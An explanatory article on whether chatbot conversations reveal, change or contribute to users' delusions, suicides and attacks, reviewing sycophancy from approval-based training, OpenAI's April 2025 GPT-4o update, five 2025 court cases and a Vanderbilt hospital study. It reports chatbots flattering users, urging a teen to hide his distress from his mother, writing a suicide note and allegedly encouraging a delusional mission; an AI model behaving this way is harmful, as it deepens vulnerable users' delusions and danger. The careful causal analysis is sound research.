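# How chatbot conversations relate to users' mental states and harmful acts

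## The question and the terms needed to study it

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Well-known examples include ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Character.AI, which all run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly. People use chatbots for homework, code and recipes, but also to talk about loneliness, failing marriages, strange ideas and wanting to die. Some users have later killed themselves or attacked other people, and families, police and journalists have read what they typed. Psychiatrists have also described patients whose false beliefs developed in connection with chatbot use.

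In public debate about these cases, people tend to treat three claims as one: that the conversation revealed the person's mental state, that it changed that state, and that it contributed to an act. A conversation contributed to a suicide or an attack if, without it, the act would have been less likely, later, or less severe. One of these claims can be true when another is false. A chat log (the stored text of the user's messages and the chatbot's replies) may accurately record despair that the chatbot did not deepen. A conversation may leave someone far more convinced of a false belief that they never act on. A chatbot could also contribute to an act without changing the user's mental state, for instance by giving information to someone who had already decided to act.

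Dana, an invented user, loses her job in March. In April she starts asking a chatbot, late at night, whether her former manager is warning other employers about her. The chatbot replies that her suspicion is understandable and that the pattern she describes is hard to explain as coincidence. Over three weeks, her messages get longer and she sounds more certain. She writes at four in the morning that she cannot go on like this. On the last night, she drives to the manager's house and attacks him.

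Dana may have had a psychotic episode that began in March, before her first message, and would have run the same course if she had kept a paper diary instead. Or she may have had a passing suspicion that a skeptical friend would have talked her out of, and three weeks of agreement from the chatbot turned it into a conviction, though a rejection letter that afternoon prompted her to go to the house. Or she may already have held the conviction, and the chatbot's replies on the last night prompted her to get in the car. The chatbot may even have helped, if talking to it every night delayed by three weeks an attack that would otherwise have come in April. The chat log would be identical in all four cases, so an investigator needs facts from outside it to choose between them, such as what Dana told her sister in March, how she was sleeping, and what people like her do when they have no chatbot.

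Even the claim that the log reveals a user's mental state, which looks like the safest claim, needs this kind of support. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can reliably infer a mental state from a transcript, since two users can write much the same words while one is agitated and rigid and the other is calm and open to correction. They add, from clinical experience, that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, while a patient whose talk seems quite detached from reality may be no danger to anyone.

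### How a chatbot comes to agree

A language model writes its reply one small piece at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far, including the user's messages and its own earlier replies, to compute a probability for every possible next piece, then selects one. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that the result can look empathic or authoritative without resting on comprehension or verified facts. Dana's suspicion is part of the text the model uses, so a reply that carries her story forward will often be probable. The model may also invent a supporting detail. Engineers call this a hallucination, a use of the word unrelated to its psychiatric sense.

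A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so companies train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this training for ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them against a set of reward signals, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

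If users press the thumbs-up button slightly more often for replies that take their side, each round of training on that feedback makes the model slightly more likely to side with users, whether or not anyone at the company wanted that. OpenAI concedes that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. The result is usually called sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the merits. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* ties the term to the training process, describing a model that exploits quirks in the people who rate it instead of giving better answers. Researchers have since used formal models to study whether a sycophantic chatbot can move even a careful reasoner toward a false belief.

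Long conversations add to the problem. By the third week, Dana and the chatbot have built up a shared story that makes up much of the text the program bases its predictions on. Safeguards also weaken as conversations lengthen, and Morrin and colleagues cite several pieces of evidence for this. After a notorious 2023 exchange between a journalist and its Bing chatbot, Microsoft found that long sessions were more likely to stray from the intended tone, and it temporarily capped their length. An analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations found that models performed worse over several turns than in one. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long exchanges. The decline varies between model versions, however. In a 40-turn test of conversations about suicide and self-harm that OpenAI published in October 2025, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable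 responses as the conversation lengthened, while the October version held fairly steady.

Many chatbots also have a memory feature, which stores facts about the user and uses them in later chats, so a new conversation no longer starts from scratch. Evidence on the effects of memory is limited. OpenAI reported cases in which it made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

### Clinical terms

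A delusion, in the usual psychiatric sense, is a fixed false belief that does not yield to contrary evidence. The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* quotes the American diagnostic manual DSM-5, which omits falsity and describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Both definitions depend on how a person responds to contrary evidence. If a chatbot agreed with the user at every turn, the chat log does not show that response, and a reader cannot tell a delusion from a strange idea that the user would have dropped when challenged.

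Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations (in the psychiatric sense, such as hearing voices) and disordered thought. Journalists and researchers use the label "AI psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use, but it is not a diagnosis. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, use it only as a descriptive label and state that they are not making a causal claim. The term is arguably too broad, because Olisaeloka and colleagues note that the available accounts describe delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thought.

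Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan. It is much more common than suicide attempts, which are much more common than deaths, so a finding about ideation cannot be applied to deaths without further evidence. Attachment here means an emotional bond with a chatbot. Researchers measure it by asking, for example, how distressed users would be to lose access or how much they rely on the chatbot's advice. Attachment is not a disorder, and someone strongly attached to a chatbot may be otherwise well.

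### From ELIZA to GPT-4o

People confided in chatbots long before the programs worked well. In the mid-1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which picked out a keyword from what the user typed and turned it into a question like a psychotherapist's. If a user mentioned trouble with a mother, ELIZA prompted the user to say more about her, but it could not develop the worry further. Users still found it comforting and empathetic, which surprised Weizenbaum, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026).

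Chatbots that could elaborate reached the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* proposing that they might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), he argued that the risk came from the strain of talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine, and that this strain grew worse when the machine confirmed far-fetched ideas. Østergaard had no verified cases then and illustrated the risk with imagined ones, such as a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot. Users and relatives later emailed him, and in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025) he called for clinical case reports, interviews with patients and controlled experiments.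 He told Aarhus University, in *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, that he was quite certain of a causal link but that "my personal opinion is quite uninteresting" until someone tests it.

By then OpenAI had accidentally made ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, more sycophantic. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later wrote that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some of the company's expert testers had felt before launch that something was slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company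 released it. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The episode is good evidence that training on approval can produce sycophancy in a product used by hundreds of millions, and that ordinary tests of user satisfaction will miss it, because sycophantic models are good at satisfying users. It is much weaker evidence about harm. Dolan connects the update with a jump in readership of Østergaard's 2023 editorial, from about 100 to more than 1,300 monthly views between May and June 2025, but OpenAI withdrew the update before May, after less than a week in service. If GPT-4o did contribute to the delusions that users reported around that period, the versions that stayed in service for months are more likely to have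 done so than the withdrawn one.

### How many people are involved

Use has more than doubled since. OpenAI counted 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and announced in July that it had passed one billion active users, CTV News reported. In September, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, but that figure is a count of accounts and browsers more than of people. Someone with two accounts, or someone who visits from two devices without logging in, may be counted twice, according to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Nobody outside the company has a reliable estimate of how many distinct people use ChatGPT.

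Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support depend heavily on the question asked. Diel and colleagues report that existing surveys put use for mental health at roughly 25 to 50 percent, based on general-population samples in Germany and the United Kingdom and samples of chatbot users in the United States. Their own study covered 812 adults with a diagnosed mental disorder who came to a psychotherapy clinic at a German university hospital between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 245 (30.1 percent) had consulted a chatbot about mental health at least once. Among the 217 who said how often they had done so in the past three months, 30 did so daily. Of the 197 who answered a question about personal crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot during a crisis, and about two thirds of those said it had not helped.

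### Selection, reverse causation and the missing comparison

A survey might find that heavy chatbot users have more delusions or suicidal thoughts than light users. The simplest explanation other than an effect of the chatbot is selection, meaning that people already in distress may use chatbots more, or use them differently. Buck and Maheux (2026), for example, surveyed 1,004 young adults in the United States in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. They divided those who had used generative AI by their score on a screening questionnaire for psychosis risk. The 267 at elevated risk, 28 percent of the users, were much more likely to report delusion-like experiences with chatbots. But people who score high on such a questionnaire would presumably also report more odd experiences with neighbors and televisions. Buck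 and Maheux note that a survey taken at one point in time does not assess whether chatbots cause symptoms.

Researchers try to correct for selection by adjusting for differences between the groups. In the German clinic, patients who had consulted chatbots were on average nearly nine years younger than those who had not, and more of them were unemployed. Patients with eating disorders and patients with anxiety disorders both used chatbots more than other patients did. When Diel and colleagues adjusted for age, the gap shrank for eating disorders but remained for anxiety disorders. Researchers can adjust only for what was measured, and few surveys measure things like how badly a person was sleeping the month before.

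Reverse causation occurs when a person's worsening illness increases their chatbot use. If an oncoming psychotic episode keeps Dana awake at four in the morning with nobody else to talk to, she spends more hours with the chatbot because her illness is getting worse. Her use and symptoms rise together, just as they would if the use were making her ill. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it plausible that causation runs both ways, with early symptoms driving heavy use and heavy use then aggravating the symptoms. In that case, it is more useful to ask how much of the worsening would remain without the conversations than to ask whether the chatbot or the illness was responsible.

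That question compares two possible outcomes for the same person. Statisticians call the outcome with the conversations Y₁ and the outcome without them Y₀, so the effect of the conversations on that person is Y₁ − Y₀. Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs, so the effect on Dana, or on anyone in a court case, has to be inferred rather than observed. For groups, a randomized trial can supply the missing comparison. It randomly assigns people to use a chatbot or not, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance, and the average outcome in the group without the chatbot estimates the average Y₀ of the group with it.

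"Without the conversations" can mean several things, though. Dana might have had no chatbot, a less agreeable chatbot, or an online forum full of people who shared her suspicion. A trial that compares a flattering chatbot with a blunt one measures the effect of flattery, but it doesn't show whether Dana would have been better off with neither.

Suicide and violence are also difficult to study because they are rare. Worldwide, roughly 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, there would be about 120,000 suicides a year among 1.2 billion chatbot users, or some 2,300 a week, even if chatbots had no influence. Many of those people would have talked to a chatbot in their last days simply because so many people use them. Press reports of such cases therefore cannot by themselves establish an effect or rule one out. If chatbots raised the rate by only one percent, 1,200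 more people would die each year, and news readers could not tell which deaths those were.

An experiment large enough to detect such effects is not feasible. A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the rate from 10 to 20 in 100,000, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. It would need more than four million in each group to detect a rise of one fifth. Ethics committees would also refuse to let researchers assign people to use a chatbot to see whether more of them died.

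Experimenters instead study outcomes that may precede a harmful act. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking people after a conversation how certain they are of a belief, whether they would still consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to keep talking, and then tracking their sleep. They also want clinicians to collect transcripts from consenting patients and link them to hospital admissions and self-harm in health records, so that researchers can finally measure how common cases are among users. An experiment can show that conversations change a person's certainty or agitation, but inferring from this that they lead to harmful acts is shaky, since most people in a disturbed state harm nobody. To study the acts themselves, researchers have to start with those that have already happened and the court and police records of them.

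## Suicides and attacks documented in court and police records

The public records of five cases from 2025 are detailed enough to trace events from the early messages to the act. Newspapers take much of their coverage of such cases from complaints, the documents that open civil lawsuits. The plaintiff's lawyers write the complaint, quote the messages that help their client, and don't have to prove their claims until trial. The company's answer is just as partisan. In two of the five cases, the death of Sophie Rottenberg and the shooting at Florida State University, journalists obtained the chat log and could read more than the messages either side had selected.

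### Sophie Rottenberg

Rottenberg, 29, had quit her job as a health policy analyst in Washington and spent the summer of 2024 traveling. That fall she was anxious and sleeping badly, and she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. She died by suicide in early February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known she was suicidal. Months later the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT.

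Rottenberg mostly asked ChatGPT for ordinary things, such as recipes, help with cover letters and names for a puppy. But she had also given it a prompt, popular on Reddit, that told it to act as a therapist called Harry. She asked Harry about medications and doses, and it answered. When she wrote that she was having suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and produced a six-step list, which included seeing a professional, contacting friends or family and calling 988, the American crisis line, though nobody knows whether she called. Later she asked ChatGPT to write her suicide note. It refused twice, and on the third request it wrote the note she left for her parents.

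Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue. OpenAI told NPR that it has kept improving ChatGPT's responses in difficult moments, with advice from mental health experts. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have shared more of her distress with the people around her, and that "she might be alive today." The log shows that Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her distress, but not whether she would otherwise have told a person. Reiley herself describes her daughter as deeply ashamed of falling apart, so she might have told nobody. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who examined the log for NPR, makes the narrower criticism that ChatGPT answered Rottenberg's requests without attending to her state of mind and never explored why she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from her therapist.

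### Adam Raine, and a study of two complaints

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They say ChatGPT gradually moved into "the role of confidant and therapist", according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they also allege ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, including the one he used.

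According to messages in the complaint, Raine told ChatGPT that only it knew about his earlier attempts. When he wrote that he wanted to tell his mother how he felt, ChatGPT replied that avoiding this was "honestly wise" for now. When he proposed leaving something in view that would have alerted her, it advised against that too.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response in court in November 2025. The company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. OpenAI argued that a full reading of the history shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The two accounts are compatible except on that claim about causation. A log can contain a hundred referrals to a crisis line and also advice to hide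 things from a mother, and the number of referrals does not show whether a referral or that advice came last, or which he took seriously. Even a full reading of the log could not establish that he would have died without ChatGPT.

The Raine suit is now part of a larger proceeding. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that in January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 suits against OpenAI. By December 1 the number had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One court now handles the evidence and legal questions that the suits share, but coordinating them does not mean the court has found that ChatGPT harmed anyone.

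In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, the literary scholars Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) analyze the messages quoted in the Raine complaint and in another about Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texas graduate who died by suicide in July 2025. They read the messages closely, as they would read fiction, and looked for recurring roles and plots. They found that ChatGPT presented itself as a physically present companion who listens, sees and will not leave. They also found that it loosened both users' ties to their families, for example by telling Shamblin that he did not have to answer his parents' messages. Near the end it treated each death as the fitting close of a story, and it praised Shamblin's goodbye note and prompted him to go on. The scholars call this "affirmative narration" and compare it to the "yes, and" rule of improvised theater, in which actors accept and build on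 each other's ideas. Unlike human actors, however, the chatbot only agrees, without creating tension.

Roine and colleagues state that they do not address whether ChatGPT caused the deaths, and that lawyers chose the excerpts to support a case. Their introduction is less careful, since it describes incidents in which long conversations "have led to users acting delusionally or even killing themselves". Near-identical assurances such as "I'm still here" recur in complaints about different users, which suggests that ChatGPT tended to write this way. The excerpts do not show how often it did so, or how often it pushed back in the pages the lawyers left out. Roine and colleagues also suggest that the model had learned the pattern of an online groomer from its training data. That is a guess, and ordinary sycophancy toward a lonely user might produce much the same messages.

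### The shooting at Florida State University

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reports five injured, while The Washington Post's *Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter* (2026) reports six, the figure authorities announced at the time. Police shot and arrested a student, Phoenix Ikner, who faces charges of murder and attempted murder. Chaney (2026), in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*, reported that his trial, once due to begin in October 2026, will now start no earlier than June 2027.

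Court filings list more than 200 AI messages as evidence. The Orlando television station WKMG obtained thousands of exchanges over a year through a records request to the state attorney's office. WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) describes them roughly in order. In 2024 the suspect, Ikner, asked whether the Oklahoma City bombing was justified, and he brought up the bomber twice more that year. Among questions about history, exercise and video games, he asked why he could not relate to people his own age and how the university handles suicides. ChatGPT replied that it could not diagnose him, described the symptoms of depression, and suggested a counselor and a crisis hotline, without giving a number. In March 2025 he asked about terrorism and earlier school shootings. In April, after a failed attempt to date someone, he wrote that everybody saw him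 as a bug. ChatGPT replied with consolation. He then asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university and how much news coverage it would get. He also asked practical questions about firearms and the campus. ChatGPT gave detailed factual answers.

There is little in the log to support WKMG's description of the question about the country's reaction as the one that appears to have set off the plan. Ikner had already thought of a shooting on his own campus when he asked how people would react to one, and his interest in mass killers went back months. None of the replies that WKMG published urges him to attack anyone, but they show that ChatGPT failed to connect his questions and answered each more or less separately. A friend who had heard about the loneliness, the suicides, the earlier massacres and then the campus, in that order, would have been alarmed.

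Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in 2026. He said that ChatGPT had advised the gunman on weapons, timing and place, and that if a person had done this, "we would be charging them with murder." OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged harm, and that it had itself identified the account after the shooting and passed it to the police. Both are largely describing the same messages, and the law has no settled way to decide whether they count as advice or as factual information. Uthmeier conceded that he is unsure whether OpenAI can be criminally liable. By October he was also suing the company, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *AI Report* (2026).

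Lawyers for the family of Robert Morales, who died in the FSU shooting, announced that they would sue. Reese Gourley, who survived it, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliates in federal court in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In one woman's suit, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A court could accept all of these arguments without deciding whether the conversations made the shooting more likely.

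### The school stabbing in Pirkkala

On May 20, 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at a school in Pirkkala, in southern Finland. All three survived. Just before the attack, he emailed a manifesto to a newspaper. *Incident 1489* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms linked to AI, cites reports from that day that the manifesto described how he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Police later said that he had run hundreds of searches with AI on violence, earlier school attacks, police procedure and how to write manifestos. Yle's *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder* lists the topics of these searches but none of the answers. The searches are good evidence that he was preparing an attack, but hardly any evidence of what the AI contributed, since it may have refused some requests and answered others with information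 found in any encyclopedia.

This is the only one of the five cases in which a court has reached a verdict on the act. The district court convicted the boy of three attempted murders and found that he had wanted to kill and to become famous. A psychiatric evaluation concluded that he was not criminally responsible because he had not understood his actions or their consequences. He received no punishment, but went into involuntary psychiatric treatment and must pay his victims about 39,600 euros. The court did not need to decide whether he would have attacked without AI in order to convict him. His illness is an obvious alternative explanation, but the chatbot's answers could still have made his preparations easier.

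### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Floridian, worked in his father's debt relief business. His family's lawsuit against Google, filed in March 2026, contains the most extreme allegations of the five cases. An opinion article in The New Republic retells them, at times as established fact. In August 2025 Gavalas was using Gemini for travel plans and help with writing, and then switched to its voice interface. According to the family, Gemini began calling him "my king", told him it was conscious and in love with him, and convinced him that federal agents were watching him to suppress evidence of conscious AI. They say that on September 29 it sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck carrying a humanoid robot, along with any witnesses. He went, but no truck appeared and he didn't attack anyone. The family alleges that Gemini then encouraged him to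 kill himself, and he was dead by October.

Google replied that the conversations were part of a long role-play, that Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times, and that its models are "not perfect". The role-play defense raises the question of who wrote the story. In the family's account, the robot, the surveillance and the mission all first appeared in Gemini's messages. If the complete log confirms this, it would be implausible to say that Gemini only reflected ideas he already had. The early messages would look quite different if he had asked for a thriller and supplied the premise. But by the time Gavalas drove to an airport to wait for a truck, he had presumably stopped treating the story as fiction, and a system that continued it would then have been reinforcing a delusion, whoever had started the story.

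### Informing, listening and endorsing

The chatbots played three roles in these cases: giving information, receiving disclosures that users made to nobody else, and endorsing a belief or a plan. A single conversation can include all three.

| Case | Gave information | Heard what others did not | Endorsed a belief or plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rottenberg | Yes, on medication (log) | Yes (log) | Wrote the note at the third request (log) |
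| Raine | Alleged | Yes (messages in complaint) | Yes (messages in complaint) |
| Florida State | Yes (log) | Despair, but no stated plan (published excerpts) | Not in published excerpts |
| Pirkkala | Searches known, answers not | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gavalas | Not reported | Not reported | Alleged |

Information contributes to an act if the person could not easily have found it elsewhere or would have given up looking. OpenAI's argument that the information in its answers was publicly available is therefore serious but incomplete. A chatbot gathers scattered facts in one sitting and answers follow-up questions, and saving that effort might matter to someone who is wavering.

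The effect of a chatbot hearing a disclosure is harder to judge, because it depends on what the user would have done without the chatbot. The user might have told a therapist or told nobody, and Rottenberg's case fits either possibility. In Raine's case, according to the messages in the complaint, he wanted to tell his mother and ChatGPT talked him out of it, which suggests that he might otherwise have told her.

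Endorsement is the most direct way for a conversation to change a mind, and the Gavalas allegations are the starkest example. In a similar case in 2023, an English court sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail to nine years for breaking into Windsor Castle to kill the queen. According to The New Republic, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika that reportedly fueled his delusions. However, the effect of endorsement is hard to separate from the user's intent. A user set on an act will rephrase and ask again, as Rottenberg did, so a chatbot that gives in to repeated requests will do so most often for the most determined users. If those users die more often, some of the difference will come from their determination rather than the chatbot's reply.

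### From cases to causes

The attacks in Tallahassee and Pirkkala would have made national news even without a chatbot, but the suicides of Rottenberg, Raine and Gavalas probably became widely known only because one was involved. All five cases figure in the debate about chatbots because of that involvement. The AI Incident Database does not include similar attacks by people who did not use AI. In October 2026, the gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety cited the Florida State case in arguing that chatbots are worsening mass shootings, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando. Testing that claim would also require data on attackers who never used a chatbot and on users who had the same kinds of conversations but attacked nobody.

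Transcripts from users who died after a chatbot endorsed their suicide plans are not enough to tell whether endorsement raised the risk of death, because they leave out how many users died after it pushed back. Suppose 10,000 users tell a chatbot about a plan to kill themselves, and it endorses the plans of 1,000 and pushes back against the other 9,000. Ten of the 1,000 die, and journalists publish their transcripts. If 90 of the 9,000 also die, the death rate is one percent in both groups, and the endorsement seems to have made no difference. If only nine of the 9,000 die, the death rate is ten times as high among users whose plans it endorsed.

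OpenAI estimates that in a given week 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculates that this is about 1.35 million of 900 million users. At the worldwide suicide rate, roughly 1,700 people in a group that size die by suicide each week. Even if all of them had shown such signs to ChatGPT that week, nearly 800 users would have shown signs for each one who died. The ratio could be much lower over a whole year, because the same people may show signs week after week. The estimate also does not separate users whom ChatGPT encouraged from those it sent to a crisis line, which is the most important comparison.

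Lawsuit counts are not much help either, because suits can be coordinated. Fortune (2025) reported that two law groups filed seven suits against OpenAI on one day in November 2025, four of them over suicides. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced suits against the company. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states had coordinated, shared the same counsel and used long identical passages. Their complaints are therefore not eight independent observations. Incident catalogs have a similar problem because they follow press coverage. The AI Incident Database holds 13 reports on the Pirkkala stabbing, 45 on the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and four on a knife attack in Zürich that seriously injured three five-year-olds. Its automatic labels for Pirkkala mistakenly list AI as the main cause and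 file the stabbing under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, so a tally of such labels would include these errors.

Many of these people were already unwell or in distress before the conversations at issue. Raine had described years of suicidal thoughts, according to OpenAI, and Rottenberg was already seeing a therapist. Companies cite such histories in their defense. The histories are relevant to how large the chatbot's effect was, but they do not show that it had none, since someone already at risk may be especially vulnerable to a bad reply. The New Republic describes Gavalas as apparently well-adjusted at the start of 2025, so that case would be the hardest of the five to explain by an earlier condition, though the description is no substitute for a psychiatric history.

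Rottenberg's death and the Florida State shooting both happened before OpenAI released its sycophantic update in late April 2025, so the update contributed to neither.

A case can establish what a chatbot wrote and when, even if it cannot establish what would have happened otherwise. One log is enough to refute a claim that a product never does something. Rottenberg's log shows that in the winter of 2024–25 ChatGPT wrote a suicide note for a user who had told it she was suicidal, after she asked three times. OpenAI could fix that fault without knowing whether it changed the outcome. Reading the whole log in order can also show whether the user or the chatbot raised an idea first. Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon who has joined the San Francisco proceeding over the death of his 15-year-old son, told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing"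 came up 32 times in three of the boy's sessions with ChatGPT. That count is hard to interpret without knowing whether the boy or ChatGPT used the words first.

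## Hospital records, case reports and accounts from affected people

The cases in court records became public because they ended in a death or an attack. Hospital records also include patients who harmed nobody, and a hospital knows how many people it treated, so researchers can at least calculate a rate. Clinicians have different impressions of that rate. John Torous, who treats psychosis at a Harvard teaching hospital, expected a wave of patients when he began reading about AI psychosis, but it never came (Harvard Gazette, *What to make of 'AI psychosis'*, 2026). Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center noticed more patients arriving with delusions involving AI (Psychiatric News, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). One psychologist there saw seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI (Becker's Behavioral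 Health, *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*).

### The Vanderbilt study

For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, the Vanderbilt group (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) then searched 578,058 of the hospital's records for notes containing AI-related keywords. The records covered 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 1, 2022, the day after ChatGPT's launch, and April 15, 2026. The group kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two researchers then read the notes and removed chance matches, which left 73 patients.

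According to the notes, 28 of the 73 had used a chatbot in a way that made their psychosis worse, and the researchers labeled these cases AI psychosis. Another 17 had used one for something neutral, such as finding recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no chatbot use recorded in their notes. The raters agreed on 86.1 percent of their classifications, and a third researcher settled the rest.

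Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (60.7 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users and 8 of the 28 patients with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in the illness may be especially vulnerable. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that these people are confused by their new experiences and "hungry for answers", which they can get from a chatbot at any hour.

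That is plausible, but the way clinicians write notes could produce much of the same difference. When someone arrives with a first episode of psychosis, staff and relatives go over the preceding weeks in detail, and all-night conversations with a chatbot are likely to come up. If a patient the clinic has known for ten years had the same habit, it might never be recorded. A patient whose recipe searches appear in a psychiatric note probably sees clinicians often, which makes a first episode unlikely. Age is a weaker explanation. The patients with AI psychosis had a median age of 27.5, against 36.5 for those with delusions about AI, but the neutral users were nearly as young, at 29.

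People who have a first psychotic episode may have had other psychiatric illnesses before it. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had stayed in a psychiatric hospital before.

The 28 patients make up 0.013 percent of everyone who received mental health care. That share does not agree with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, although Bergson and colleagues write that it "converges with" the estimate. OpenAI counted users who showed signs in one week, whether or not the chatbot had any effect on them, and it calls its numbers rough (The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*). The Vanderbilt group counted psychiatric patients over 40 months, and included only those with a diagnosis of psychosis and a note linking its worsening to a chatbot. If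 all of Vanderbilt's mental health patients had used ChatGPT and shown signs at OpenAI's average rate, about 150 would have shown them in any single week, compared with the 28 counted over the whole 40 months.

The 0.013 percent is also a poor guide to the risk for people with psychosis, because most people who receive mental health care do not have it. The paper does not give the number who do, but if it were one in twenty, the 28 patients would be about 0.26 percent of them, and the share among those who used chatbots would be higher. All of these figures are too low to the extent that clinicians didn't ask about chatbots or didn't record the answer. Still, 28 patients in 40 months is fewer than one a month at a very large center, so Torous could easily have seen no wave even if the problem is real.

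### Catalyst, amplifier, coauthor, object

Bergson and colleagues also sorted the 28 cases by the role the chatbot played. They took the four roles from a typology that Torous had published with the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and the patient adviser Spencer Roux.

| Role | What the chatbot does | Vanderbilt patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catalyst | Sets off psychotic symptoms in someone who was previously healthy | 3 |
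| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | 6 |

One patient did not fit any of the roles. Torous gave Harvard Gazette examples of a chatbot as object, amplifier and coauthor. In the first, a person who is developing schizophrenia comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia. In the second, a chatbot draws someone with a well-managed mental illness into a fake romance, so that the person stays up all night and withdraws from other people. His example of a coauthor is the chatbot that supported the Windsor Castle intruder's plan to kill the queen.

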